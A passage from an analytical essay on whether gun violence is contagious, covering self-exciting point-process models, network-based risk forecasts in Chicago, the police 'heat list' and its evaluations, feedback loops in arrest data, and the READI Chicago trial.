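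The opposite error matters more for contagion. A fixed trait can't cause a burst of crimes, but leaving it out of a model's background rate can still inflate the estimate of contagion. Reinhart and Greenhouse ran 100 simulations with two unrelated risk factors, then fitted a model that omitted one. On average, the model overestimated the number of crimes that each crime triggers by 0.18 and the duration of the effect by 70%. Places with the missing factor have more crime all the time, so crimes there keep following other crimes, and the model attributes this to stronger and longer-lasting triggering.

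Reinhart and Greenhouse found the same pattern in 2,892 burglaries in Pittsburgh. When population density was the only risk factor in the model, each burglary appeared to trigger an average of 0.76 others. Adding home ownership and several other characteristics of each block lowered the estimate to 0.59. By the cluster formula, the average number of burglaries that follow from each background burglary then falls from 3.2 to 1.4. Adding earlier thefts as predictors lowered the triggering estimate further, to 0.45. Even then, the researchers saw signs of missing risk factors and warned that their estimates might be too high.

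Missing events, by contrast, lower the estimate of contagion. If a crime triggers others just outside the study area, the researcher doesn't count them. In a simulation in which each crime triggered an average of 0.5 others, this lowered the estimate to 0.34. The Chicago network model left out people's own risk factors, which probably inflated its contagion term. But it could also have missed some spread to or from people outside its network, and the size of the net error is unknown.

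### Letting the background change

Some researchers have tried to estimate a changing background and triggering together. Mohler (2013), in *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data*, let the background fluctuate at random from week to week. He attributed 52% of violent crime in one Chicago police beat to triggering, plus or minus 7 percentage points. When he ran the method on simulated data with no triggering, it still attributed up to a sixth of the rate to triggering in busy periods. The error could be larger on real data, because the simulated background fluctuated exactly as the model assumed. In the Chicago beat, the estimated fluctuations lasted about a week and a half. A sixty-day feud lasts much longer, so the model might well treat part of it as triggering.

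*Cox-Hawkes* (2022) also combined triggering with a randomly changing background, and applied this model to 1,171 gunshots in Washington. The combined model predicted the gunshots better than either part did alone, but that doesn't show that it correctly separated triggered gunshots from background ones.

Recent theoretical work has made it easier to model backgrounds that change over time. Kwan, Chen and Dunsmuir (2024), in *Likelihood inference of the non-stationary Hawkes process with non-exponential kernel*, study how to estimate such models and call the usual constant background unrealistic for many applications. *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025) ties the background to a measured outside variable and provides tests of whether that variable matters. This could help account for a hot summer, because weather stations record temperatures, but not for a feud that nobody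 recorded. *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for learning which members of a network excite which others while their background rates change. Applying these guarantees to shootings would still require an assumption about how a shared feud affects the background rates.

Applied work on gun violence still often restricts the background heavily. *Atlanta Gun Violence Modeling via Nonstationary Spatio-temporal Point Processes* (Dong and Xie, 2024) studied 15,940 gunshot reports. The model's background varies between neighbourhoods according to six census measures, such as income and population, but stays constant over time, even though gunfire in Atlanta surges around major holidays. The model forecast weekly counts better than its competitors. A more standard self-exciting model did worse than repeating the previous week's count.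 Dong and Xie leave separating the effects of neighbourhood characteristics from contagion to later research.

Ko, Zhang and Holbrook (2026), in *Scaling Hawkes Processes*, analysed 412,376 acts of gun violence across the United States from 2014 to 2024. The background rate in their model changes over time but is the same everywhere, whether in a large city or an empty desert. They estimated that each event triggers 1.15 others, after an average of 76 weeks. Taken literally, this estimate implies that gun violence would keep growing without limit. The fitted background accounts for only about 2% of events, so nearly all the difference between dangerous and safe places has to count as triggering.

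The 95% credible interval runs only from 1.15 to 1.16, which Ko and colleagues call "particularly distressing". They write that they cannot fully trust the result without comparing other models. The interval is narrow because the dataset is huge, and its calculation assumes the flat map.

The table compares these estimates with the one from the Chicago network.

| Data | What the background can follow | Share attributed to triggering | Average delay |
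| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington gunshots | Differences between places and citywide changes over about two weeks | 13% | 10 minutes |
| Violent crime in a Chicago police beat | Random changes from week to week | 52% | 4 weeks |
| Pittsburgh burglaries | Recorded differences between blocks, but no changes over time | About 59% | 47 days |
| Gunshot victims in the Chicago network | Seasons, but no differences between people | 63% | 125 days |
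| Gun violence across the United States | Changes over time, but no differences between places | About 98% | 76 weeks |

The studies with the least flexible backgrounds tend to estimate the most triggering and the longest delays. They cover different crimes and measure them differently, so this pattern can't prove that the backgrounds caused the differences in the estimates. But it is what we would expect from Reinhart and Greenhouse's simulations.

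### Do Washington and Chicago contradict each other?

The 13% and the 63% measure different things, because the Washington study links shootings by place and the Chicago study links victims by their ties. If someone shoots Carl on one side of the city and Amir on the other side three months later, the Chicago model can connect the two shootings, but the Washington model can't because they are too far apart in distance and time.

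Most of the gunfire in Washington also hit nobody. If 63% of the 577 firearm assaults in 2011 resulted from earlier shootings, with delays of several months, that would be about 360 assaults, or 5% of the gunshot events that the microphones recorded that year. They could easily go unnoticed among the 87% of events that the model classified as background. Loeffler and Flaxman acknowledge that gang retaliation may spread through social networks instead of geographic space, and say that future research must distinguish clustering in a network from spread through it.

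Loeffler and Flaxman argue that any response to contagious violence that takes more than a few minutes will probably come too late, but Papachristos wants outreach workers to support a victim's friends for months. Both could be right, since a gunfight may end in minutes while the people around a victim remain in danger for much longer.

But timing supports the Washington finding better than the Chicago one. The ten-minute delay in Washington is far shorter than any feud, so the two are fairly easy to tell apart. The delays in Chicago are about as long as a feud might last, and giving each group of friends its own changing background wouldn't separate contagion from feuds. A background flexible enough to fit a sixty-day feud could also fit a slow series of revenge shootings, and the estimate of contagion would shrink even if the contagion were real. Researchers would need information besides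 the dates, such as a record of the feuds, or cases in which only luck decided whether a bullet hit.

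## Do contacts predict risk beyond a person's own record?

An outreach worker deciding whom to visit this week needs a good estimate of who is in danger. A contact's injury can improve that estimate whether it causes the danger or is only correlated with it, so she doesn't need to wait for researchers to settle whether shootings spread.

*Everything Is Prediction*, an account of machine learning as Bayesian inference, points out that a feature may even predict an outcome because the outcome causes it. For example, unexplained weight loss helps predict a cancer diagnosis because cancer causes weight loss.

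In the two-type population, a contact's event is indirect evidence of a person's unrecorded type, though the event itself affects nobody. Indirect evidence is less useful when better evidence is available, and a person's own history is usually better evidence.

### Adding ten periods of history

We can use Bayes' rule to combine a contact's event with the individual's own history. We start with the odds that the individual is high-risk, given what happened to the contact, and multiply them by how many times more likely the individual's history is for a high-risk person than for a low-risk one.

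Of the 7,000 individuals whose contact had an event, 5,500 are high-risk and 1,500 are low-risk, so the odds are 3.67 to 1. For those whose contact had no event, the odds are 14,500 to 18,500, or 0.78 to 1. Now suppose that the individual also went through ten earlier periods without an event. The probability of this is 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% for a high-risk person and 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% for a low-risk one, a ratio of 0.0472. The new odds are

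- 3.67 × 0.0472 = 0.173 if the contact had an event, which is a 14.7% chance of being high-risk;
- 0.78 × 0.0472 = 0.037 if the contact had none, which is a 3.6% chance.

The individual's risk in the next period is therefore 8.7% in the first case (0.147 × 30% + 0.853 × 5%) and 5.9% in the second. If the individual instead had three events in the ten periods, the history multiplies the odds by (0.30/0.05)³ × (0.70/0.95)⁷ = 25.5, and the contact's event hardly matters.

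| Individual's own record | Risk if contact had an event | Risk if contact had none | Difference before rounding (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing recorded | 24.6% | 16.0% | 8.7 |
| No events in ten periods | 8.7% | 5.9% | 2.8 |
| One event in ten periods | 19.6% | 10.8% | 8.8 |
| Two events in ten periods | 28.0% | 22.8% | 5.2 |
| Three events in ten periods | 29.7% | 28.8% | 0.9 |

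A long record doesn't always make the contact redundant. One event in ten periods is more than we would expect from a low-risk person and less than from a high-risk one, so this history doesn't make clear which type the person is. The contact's event then changes the predicted risk as much as it would with no record. About a fifth of the population has this history.

But in the table, having an affected contact never raises a person's risk above that of someone with one more event of their own. For example, someone with no events and an affected contact has an 8.7% risk, compared with 10.8% for someone with one event and an unaffected contact. An agency that can help only the people at highest risk would therefore choose almost the same people with or without the contacts' records. Yet among people with no events of their own, those with an affected contact have about 1.5 times the risk of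 the others. A study could therefore find a strong association between contacts' injuries and a person's risk even when those injuries barely change the list of people to help.

These results assume that the analyst observed the contact for only one period. If she knew the contact's type, the risk after ten quiet periods would be 12.5% for someone with a high-risk contact and 5.1% for someone with a low-risk one. This difference is enough to change some of the ranking, so answering the question requires real data.

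### Forecasting who will be shot in Chicago

Heller and colleagues used 12.7 million Chicago police records from 1999 to 2019 to forecast who would suffer a gunshot injury in the next 18 months. They chose injuries over arrests because a model that predicts arrests for shootings would partly predict whom the police decide to pursue. Most shootings in the city don't lead to an arrest, and in the early 2010s police made one in fewer than 10% of nonfatal shootings.

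They included people whom police had arrested at least once, or recorded as victims at least twice, in the 50 months before a forecast date. Across four forecast dates, 643,975 people qualified. The model had 1,411 features for each person. Of these, 492 described the person's own arrests, 306 described the person's own experiences as a victim, and 13 described demographic facts such as age and police beat. The remaining 600 were network features, which mostly counted recent arrests and injuries among the person's contacts and their contacts' contacts.

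This study counted two people as contacts if police had arrested both for the same incident, or had arrested one for an incident in which the other was the victim. Unlike the 2017 network study, it used only contacts from incidents before each forecast date.

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. In the final test, it scored 327,181 people on their risk of being shot in the 18 months from April 2018. Of the 500 people it ranked highest, 83, or 16.6%, became shooting victims, which is 106 times the rate for the whole city. The model was also fairly well calibrated overall, since its predicted risks added up to 2,658 victims among the people scored and the actual number was 2,827.

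Even with this accuracy, 417 of the 500 people with the highest scores were not shot. The model also missed most victims. Chicago had 4,244 shooting victims in the period, and a third of them had no score because they had too little recent contact with the police. Of the 4,244 people with the highest scores, 486 were shot. Those victims averaged 2.1 arrests in the previous year, compared with 0.2 for victims ranked lower, so the model worked best on people with plenty of recent history.

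### Keeping the answers out of the test

It is easy to overestimate a model's accuracy when the data include people who are linked to each other. Researchers often split their data at random, fit the model to one part and test it on the other. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) shows that this can inflate measured accuracy when siblings end up in different parts. Training data about one sibling contain a good deal of information about the other, and the measured accuracy falls when the researchers keep siblings in the same part.

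Suppose a feud gets Amir and Carl shot in the summer of 2018, and a random split puts Amir in the training data and Carl in the test data. The model could learn from Amir's injury that men with a certain kind of arrest in a certain police beat were in danger that summer, and so appear to predict Carl's. A forecaster in April 2018 would not have known about either injury. Leaving out the network features would not solve this, because the two men's outcomes would still be related and their other features might still be similar.

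*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) counts dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the same dependence will exist where people use the model. Related samples cause the same problem in other fields. *Refnd* (2026) proposes a way of splitting relational data, mainly for biochemical applications, and reports that it gives lower, more cautious accuracy estimates than random splits.

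Heller and colleagues split their data by time. They used the first two forecast dates to train the model, the third to tune it and the fourth to test it. The 18-month outcome periods did not overlap, so no injury from the test period could appear in the training data. The same person could still appear at several dates, so they also tried three procedures that never trained a model on the people it would later score. The top 4,244 included between 476 and 501 victims under these procedures, compared with 486 under the main one, which suggests that repeated appearances had not inflated the result.

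### Taking the contacts away

To find out what each kind of information contributed, Heller and colleagues removed it and trained the model again.

| Information available to the model | Victims in the top 500 | Victims in the top 4,244 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 83 | 486 |
| Everything except network features | 76 | 483 |
| Everything except own arrests | 67 | 432 |
| Everything except own arrests and network features | 63 | 383 |
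| Own arrests only | 88 | 446 |
| Own arrests and network features only | 76 | 436 |
| Network features only | 68 | 330 |

Without the network features, the model found three fewer victims in the top 4,244. Without the person's own arrests it found 54 fewer, and without either it found 103 fewer. If arrests and contacts carried separate information, removing both would have reduced the total by about 57 (3 + 54). The other 46 are roughly the number of victims that the model could find with either kind of information alone but missed when both were removed. Adding contacts helps the model find 49 more victims when it lacks the person's own arrests, but only three more when it has them.

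We would expect this overlap if contacts are mainly a proxy for something that a person's own arrests also reveal. We would also expect it if contacts influence people but that influence already shows in their arrests, so the test doesn't distinguish contagion from homophily.

The figure of three victims is a rough estimate. When Heller and colleagues removed the network features under their three alternative training procedures, the losses were 28, 13 and 12 victims. None of these differences is statistically significant, and they all involve the same victims, so they aren't four independent tests. But the model did worse without the network features every time, and for lists of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 people the full model was detectably better. The contacts' records probably add a little, though an agency would struggle to notice the difference on most lists.

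Simple correlations also show that information about a person's contacts partly overlaps with the person's own record. Across the first two forecast dates, the number of a person's contacts who had ever been shot had a correlation of 0.098 with the person's later injury. The correlation fell by about half, to 0.052, after the researchers controlled for the person's recent arrests and latest gang affiliation. The hundreds of other features about the person may account for much of the remaining association.

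Contacts mattered more in models restricted to 50 features, which were chosen by a simple statistical procedure. These models identified 477 victims with network features and 435 without them. Some of this gap may be chance, but a few facts about someone's contacts may stand in for a detailed history that a small model can't include.

The network features also partly reflect the person's own arrests, which create many of the ties. The contacts' conduct by itself would therefore probably identify fewer victims than the 330 found with network features alone.

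### When the own record is short

Nearly everyone in the Chicago test had a fairly substantial police record, because a score required one. The two-type example suggests that contacts are often most useful for people with no record. Police data are poorly suited to testing this, because people who have never appeared in an incident have no recorded ties either.

Banks have better data for this question because they can observe a customer's family or business partners before the customer first borrows. In *On the dynamics of credit history and social interaction features*, Muñoz-Cancino, Bravo and colleagues (2022) followed 76,209 people and 20,835 companies that took out their first loan from a Latin American bank in 2018. For each of the first twelve months, they trained one model on the borrower's own finances and another that also used the contacts' finances. Both forecast whether the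 borrower would fall more than 90 days behind on payments within the next year.

For individuals, contacts improved predictions most at the time of the loan application, and the gain faded almost entirely as the borrower built up a history. The same happens to the proxy in the two-type population. The comparison isn't perfect, because borrowers who defaulted or paid off their loans left the sample. But for companies, the gain lasted all year.

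One possible reason is that the contacts were different. The individuals' networks were mainly spouses, parents and children, and the researchers fixed these ties at the start. The companies' networks linked them to owners, employees and trading partners, and changed every month. If a company's largest customer runs out of money, the company may soon miss payments too, even if its own record is spotless. The customer's record then adds information that the company's own record lacks, whereas a relative's finances may mostly reflect a shared background that the borrower's own payments soon reveal.

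The two-type example leaves out this kind of news because it assumes that nobody's risk changes. We can learn little from Amir's ten quiet years about his danger from a feud that began last week, and Carl's gunshot wound may be the first sign of that feud. The Chicago removal test counted injuries over 18 months, so it could have missed a large but brief benefit from knowing about a contact's recent injury. It supports the narrower conclusion that contacts add little to a detailed police record for listing the people at highest risk over the next 18 months.

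### Why removal beats "feature importance"

A quicker way to judge a feature is to shuffle its values among people and, without retraining the model, measure how much worse its predictions become. This measure, called permutation importance, can mislead badly when features are related, as a person's arrests and contacts are.

Heller and colleagues say they retrained because shuffling a feature can exaggerate how much a model needs it. If two features are nearly copies of each other and the model relies on the first, shuffling the first ruins its predictions, even though a model trained without that feature would use the second and do just as well.

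Shuffling also creates combinations of features that no real person could have. It might give someone with no recorded incidents the contacts of a man arrested alongside five others. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, use the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. The model's training data contained no such cases, so its errors on them are a poor measure of how useful the feature is for real people.

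Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem with simulated data in which they knew the true effect of each of ten features. Two of the features were strongly correlated, and three others had the same effect as those two. Permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three in both random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. When all the features were independent, the ranking was correct. One alternative they recommend is to remove a feature and refit the model.

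The credit study shows that features can rank as very important while adding much less to accuracy. Muñoz-Cancino and colleagues used Shapley values, a different measure of importance that divides each prediction among the features that produced it. Network features accounted for 63.8% of the importance when companies applied for loans, but adding them to the companies' own data improved the forecasts by only about 8% on one measure of accuracy and 10% on another. The importance figure alone could therefore lead readers to overestimate how much the bank needed information about a company's contacts.

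Removal also has a weakness. When two features duplicate each other, removing either one alone does not worsen predictions, so both look useless. Heller and colleagues avoided this problem by also removing arrests and contacts together. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) points out that permutation and removal measure different quantities when features are correlated, so the choice depends on the question. Permutation shows how a particular model behaves. An agency deciding whether to collect data on people's contacts needs to know how well it could predict risk without that data, which removal measures.

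### High risk is not the same as high benefit

Even a perfect forecast would not show whom a programme can help. The Chicago model predicts *Y*(0), a person's outcome without the programme, but the benefit is the difference between *Y*(0) and *Y*(1), the outcome with the programme.

A hypothetical programme has 100 places for men at risk of being shot. One group has a 16% risk, which the programme would lower by a tenth because it can't do much about their feuds. A second group has an 8% risk, which the programme would cut in half. Ranking by risk would give the places to the first group, which would prevent 1.6 shootings on average, but giving them to the second group would prevent four.

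Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined how risk relates to benefit in five randomised trials, including a job training programme, grants to very poor families in India and smaller school classes in Tennessee. People at higher risk tended to benefit more in most of the trials, but the estimates were noisy, and in the job training trial risk and benefit were essentially unrelated. Choosing people by risk generally looked better than choosing at random, though the confidence intervals overlapped in every trial.

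Choosing people by predicted benefit is hard to do. With the data available, the Tennessee trial was the only one of five in which it clearly beat choosing by risk. It did much better in all five when Sharma and Wilder gave the model some of the outcomes in advance. Part of that advantage arises because a model given the outcomes can also pick people who did well by luck.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that benefit is much harder to estimate than baseline risk, and that nobody can check estimates of benefit on data from before the programme. It also gives a moral reason for sometimes choosing whom to help by risk anyway, since people may think those in the greatest need should come first even if others would gain more.

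Heller and colleagues recognise that predicting a person's risk does not show that a programme would reduce it. They calculate that a programme for the 500 people with the highest scores could cost up to $190,900 per person and still pay for itself if it halved their risk of being shot. The forecast is evidence for the level of risk in this calculation, but not that a programme would halve it, which would require a trial.

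Selecting participants with high scores does make such a trial easier to run. If participants had the same average risk as people in the top 1% of scores, 12.3%, researchers would need about 680 of them to detect a halving of the risk. If they had the 7.9% risk of people in the next 1%, researchers would need 1,092. READI Chicago, a randomised trial of a violence prevention programme, used a closely related model to find some of its participants.

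## What happened when such scores were used in Chicago?

In 2012, five years before READI Chicago began recruiting, the Chicago Police Department started scoring people with arrest records to forecast who would be shot. It continued until November 2019. The department called the result the Strategic Subject List, and the press called it the "heat list". The model at first used only peer features and later dropped them, so the list's history is a poor guide to the value of data on contacts unless we consider each version separately.

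### A list built only from contacts

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed the model with federal grants. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version as having two inputs. One was the number of homicide victims directly tied to the individual, meaning people who had been arrested with the individual and were later killed. The other was the number of victims two ties away. Both counts covered five years and gave more weight to recent arrests.

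If someone had killed Carl, Amir and Dina would each have had one direct tie to a victim, and Bea would have had one indirect tie. Amir's two arrests would have mattered only because they created ties.

The model expressed risk as a multiple of the general public's. Some people with many ties got multiples in the thousands. The researchers attributed these mostly to the curve they had fitted and capped the scores at "500+". In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list. They averaged 1.2 direct and 7.3 indirect ties to victims. They had also been arrested an average of 19 times, compared with 11 for other people with at least one such tie. The score used only peer features, but it still picked out people with long arrest records because each arrest can add a tie.

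Over the next year, three of the 426 people on the list (0.7%) were killed. That is about twice the rate among the 17,754 other people with a tie to a victim and 47 times the city's rate. But the average score on the list was 269. Three deaths are too few to measure a rate precisely, but even the top of a 95% confidence interval is only about 140 times the city's rate, so the scores were probably much too high. The city had 405 homicides that year, and 402 of the victims were not on the list.

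### When the contacts dropped out

The only training material the department wrote for its commanders covered version 3 and listed arrests with people who had been involved in shootings as one of the inputs. Version 5 no longer used that input, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). It used a person's age at the latest arrest, gang affiliation and recent trend in crime incidents, along with the number of times the person had been the victim of a shooting or assault and the number of times they had been arrested for violence, weapons or narcotics.

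The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) attributes the change to the institute's finding that people's own recent involvement in crime provided "much more important determinants of risk" than their associations with victims. According to the press release, version 5 was more than three times as accurate as version 1, but it gives no figures for how much each input contributed. The institute's finding fits the later test by Heller and colleagues, in which contacts added little to a detailed police record.

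Version 6, launched in January 2019 as the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, also dropped gang affiliation and narcotics arrests. It is unclear whether it used contacts again. The Chicago Police Department described a model that based each person's score on six facts about that person, none of them about contacts. But Hollywood, one of the evaluators of version 1, described a second stage in the 2024 presentation *Person-Based Predictive Policing*. This stage adjusted the scores so that people with many arrests in common had similar ones. The department's published data included counts of contacts who had been involved in shootings, so both accounts may be partly right.

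Some of the best-known complaints are about version 5, so they have nothing to do with contacts. In *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, Posadas (2017) analysed the scores of 398,684 people, which the department released after a legal fight with the Chicago Sun-Times. Age alone accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores. The department had said that people came to its attention at scores of 250 and above, but 287,404 people (72%) scored higher than 250, so that threshold does little to help officers decide whom to visit.

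### Did being on the list make a difference?

The department hired Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood's employer, the nonprofit research organisation RAND Corporation, to evaluate the programme, and the three researchers examined whether the 2013 list had protected anyone. The department would not choose people for the list at random. However, staff reviewed the scores by hand, and each district was supposed to get 20 names regardless of how many high scorers it had. Some people were therefore left off the list despite having scores similar to those of people on it, and they provided a usable comparison group.

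The researchers started with the 17,754 unlisted people who had a tie to a victim. They estimated each person's chance *p* of being listed from age, arrests, ties, score and other recorded facts, then weighted that person by *p*/(1 − *p*), so someone with an 80% chance counted as four people and someone with a 20% chance as a quarter of one. The weighted group was as informative as about 273 equally weighted people. It closely resembled the listed group, but its scores were somewhat lower, so the researchers also adjusted for score in a regression.

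| Outcome in the following year | Listed people compared with similar unlisted people | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shot | 0.80 times | 0.58 |
| Killed | 1.04 times | 0.96 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 times | 0.01 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 times | 0.33 |
| Arrested for anything | 1.22 times | 0.18 |
| Stopped and recorded on a contact card | 1.48 times | 0.007 |

The researchers detected no effect on whether people were shot or killed, although these outcomes were so rare that the study could have missed a moderate effect. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list came out. But the researchers found similar falls when they tested the data as if the list had come out in any of the previous six months, so the decline had begun before the list was released.

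The increase in shooting arrests is based on nine people in the listed group and five in the matched group. Saunders and colleagues tested five outcomes related to gun violence, and a standard correction for multiple tests would raise the *p*-value to about 0.07. If the increase was real, the department plausibly explained it by saying that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. The researchers saw little sign that the list had led to more shootings, though the data gave the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests.

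How people were selected for the list could also explain the increase. The staff who reviewed the scores used police intelligence that was not in the researchers' data. If they used it to pick people they suspected of shootings, those people might have been arrested more often even without a list. Weighting on the data the researchers had would not correct for that.

The study tested what happened when police received the names, and the department was right to reply that it had not tested the model. Most districts did little with the names. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and found that officers mainly sought more contact with listed people. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 of the 48 management presentations the researchers observed. The lack of an effect on victimisation is weak evidence about the usefulness of peer features, because even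 a perfect forecast would not have helped much if officers had no good way to act on it.

### One score for victims and suspects

The first version estimated only the risk of being killed. People who used its list to find suspects mistook that forecast for evidence about what someone had already done. Later versions gave each person a single score for the risk of being either a victim or an offender in a shooting.

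The department used these scores for different purposes. In its Custom Notifications programme, police officers visited people at home with community members and social service workers. They warned the person about the risk of being shot or imprisoned, and offered help. But under the department's orders, people who had been visited could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. District commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme that aimed to "detain, convict, and incarcerate" repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports.

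The department wrote in its description of version 6 that the model was never used in enforcement decisions of any kind. Yet in August 2019, seven months after version 6 replaced an older score, the order governing the prosecution programme still referred to that older score.

### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General, a city watchdog, reviewed versions 5 and 6. As of July 2018, 399,412 people had a version 5 score, and by March 2019, 313,513 people had a version 6 risk tier. Anyone arrested in the four years before the calculation received a score, including people arrested only for a nonviolent misdemeanour. People who had been shot but never arrested received no score, because the police department had no unique identifier for victims.

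In the advisory, the Inspector General called the scores unreliable, meaning that they were not a sound basis for police work, but did not measure how accurate the forecasts were. Posadas had said the scores were recalculated every day, but the department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. So a man shot in 2017 kept his old score, and someone first arrested that year had none. The data also contained smaller errors, such as crimes recorded after a person's death.

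Few officers had learned what the scores meant. One commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified only 16.3% as confirmed members. Two commanders knew of no formal training, and the available material described inputs that version 5 no longer used. An officer who relied on that material would have believed that a high score reflected dangerous contacts, but it mostly reflected a person's young age.

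All sworn officers could see the scores, whether or not their work required it, and nobody monitored how they used them. The sheriff's office had access under a 2015 agreement, prosecutors sometimes received defendants' scores, and briefings to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether a victim or offender had one. Senior staff nonetheless told the Inspector General that no outside agency had access. The scores also counted arrests that led to no charge or ended in acquittal, so people could face consequences for crimes they were never convicted of.

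The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its grant period ran out. AP's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reported in January 2020 that, according to a spokesman, the decision followed another RAND review. That review found that the model might well identify people at higher risk of being shot, but its scores went out of date quickly and took a lot of work to maintain. The department could not easily have continued alone, because it had never received the algorithm from the institute.

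### How a score can produce its own evidence

A risk score can also change the records used to calculate the next score. This is one source of selective labels, which are outcomes recorded more often for people who are already being watched. Arrests are especially prone to this problem. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2016 only 26% of homicides and 5% of nonfatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest. Whether a shooter has an arrest on record therefore depends heavily on whom the police investigate.

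Suppose a score counts both a person's own arrests and those of the person's contacts:

1. Someone shoots Carl. Amir's score rises, and officers begin to stop Amir more often.
2. One night they find Amir and a friend, Eli, in a park after closing time and arrest them both for trespassing. Plenty of other people cut through the park at night, but no officer is following them.
3. Amir now has a third arrest. Eli, who had no record, has an arrest, a direct tie to Amir and an indirect tie to Carl.
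4. At the next update, the scores of Amir and Eli both rise. So does Bea's, because one of her contacts has a new arrest. Officers start to stop Eli and Bea too.

None of them has become more dangerous. A score without peer features could also start this cycle, but it would rise only for people the police had arrested. With peer features, it also rises for Bea, who was at home.

A hypothetical example shows how convincing the resulting data can look. In a city of 10,000 residents, the police have flagged 1,000 people, who carry illegal guns exactly as often as everyone else.

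| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| People who carry an illegal gun | 100 (10%) | 900 (10%) |
| Share of carriers whom police catch | 50% | 10% |
| People arrested for carrying | 50 (5%) | 90 (1%) |

In the arrest records, flagged people appear five times as likely to carry a gun. An analyst who tests the score against these records will conclude that it works, and a model trained on them will flag the same people again. If the 50 flagged people whom police arrest have four contacts each, the arrests can also raise the scores of up to 200 others.

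A random check would reveal the mistake, but more arrest data of the same kind would not. Suppose officers pick 200 unflagged people at random and check them as thoroughly as they check flagged people. About 20 of the 200 carry a gun, and officers catch half of them. That is ten people, or 5%, the same rate as among flagged people. If flagged people were five times as likely to carry, officers would have caught only about two.

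The people must be chosen at random, because officers who picked those who looked suspicious would find more guns and learn little about the rest. The check also needs a larger sample when the outcome is rarer. If 1% of people carried guns, officers would expect to catch one carrier among the 200, which is too few to distinguish between the two possibilities.

At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the sociologist Sarah Brayne described a Los Angeles police programme called Operation LASER. It gave people five points each for a violent crime, a known gang affiliation, a handgun arrest, and being on parole or probation. The resulting list was too long, so the department added a point for every contact with the police. It told officers to seek out and stop the people with the most points. Each stop then raised a person's score and made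 another stop more likely.

The evidence for such a cycle is weaker in Chicago. The evaluation of the 2013 list shows that police recorded more contact with the people on it, but not that they arrested them significantly more often overall. The department also never updated that list during the evaluation, and it later left the scores unchanged for more than two years. New arrests couldn't raise anyone's score during those periods, although outdated scores are bad forecasts.

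The list may still have made the model look more accurate than it was. Saunders and colleagues cite the developers' report that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If involvement included arrests for shootings, as it did in version 6, and detectives looked for suspects on the list, then the list would have caused some of the arrests that counted as successful predictions.

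Random searches would be intrusive and generally unlawful, so researchers usually look for an outcome that doesn't depend on police attention. Gunshot injuries nearly meet this requirement, because Illinois law requires health workers to report them to the police and most people who are shot seek treatment. Heller and colleagues, who predicted these injuries, found that 78% of Black men who were shot had had enough police contact to receive a score, compared with half or fewer of the victims in other groups. But among people with scores, the model did not overestimate Black men's average risk. Forecasts based on uneven police records can therefore still be right on average for each group if the outcome is well measured.

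### Sending the names to outreach workers

READI Chicago also used police records, but the names went to outreach workers who offered the men a job and therapy. A mistaken referral wastes money and a place that someone else could have used, but it doesn't expose the man to extra stops or harsher charges. Bhatt and colleagues evaluated the programme in a randomised trial with 2,456 men from five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods.

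An algorithm closely related to the model of Heller and colleagues identified some of the men by ranking people on their risk of becoming a victim of gun violence or being arrested for it over the next 18 months. Local outreach workers referred other men they knew, and a smaller group came from jail or parole. Half of the men, chosen at random, were offered up to 18 months of paid work combined with cognitive behavioural therapy, in which participants practised noticing and questioning the quick judgements that can turn an argument into a shooting.

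Outcomes among the men who received no offer show how much danger the participants would otherwise have faced. Over 20 months, this control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men, 52 times the rate for average Chicagoans. This comparison also tests the referrals, and it avoids the problem of selective labels because most of these injuries enter the records whether or not police are watching the victim.

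Fifty-five percent of the men who received an offer attended at least one day. The trial's main outcome, an average of three measures of serious violence, showed no statistically significant change (*p* = 0.26). The table shows the estimated effects on the men who took part, with *p*-values adjusted for testing several outcomes.

| Outcome over 20 months | All participants | Participants referred by outreach workers |
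| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 65% lower (*p* = 0.13) | 79% lower (*p* = 0.03) |
| Shooting and homicide victimisations | 12% lower (*p* = 0.8) | 43% lower (*p* = 0.08) |

Arrests for other serious violence were 11% higher among all participants, but this estimate was too imprecise to show whether the programme raised or lowered them (*p* = 0.7). The trial doesn't establish that READI reduced violence in general. The results for men referred by outreach workers are more encouraging, and Bhatt and colleagues had planned to analyse this group separately before they saw the data. Participants being caught less often could explain a fall in arrests, but it would less easily explain a fall in injuries.

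The two main sources of referrals were an algorithm and outreach workers. Men chosen by the algorithm had a higher predicted risk on average. But Bhatt and colleagues found that, at almost every level of predicted risk, the men referred by outreach workers were involved in more gun violence afterwards. The outreach workers evidently knew something that was not in the police records. They might have known, for example, that a dispute had started last week, which an arrest record from two years ago can't show.

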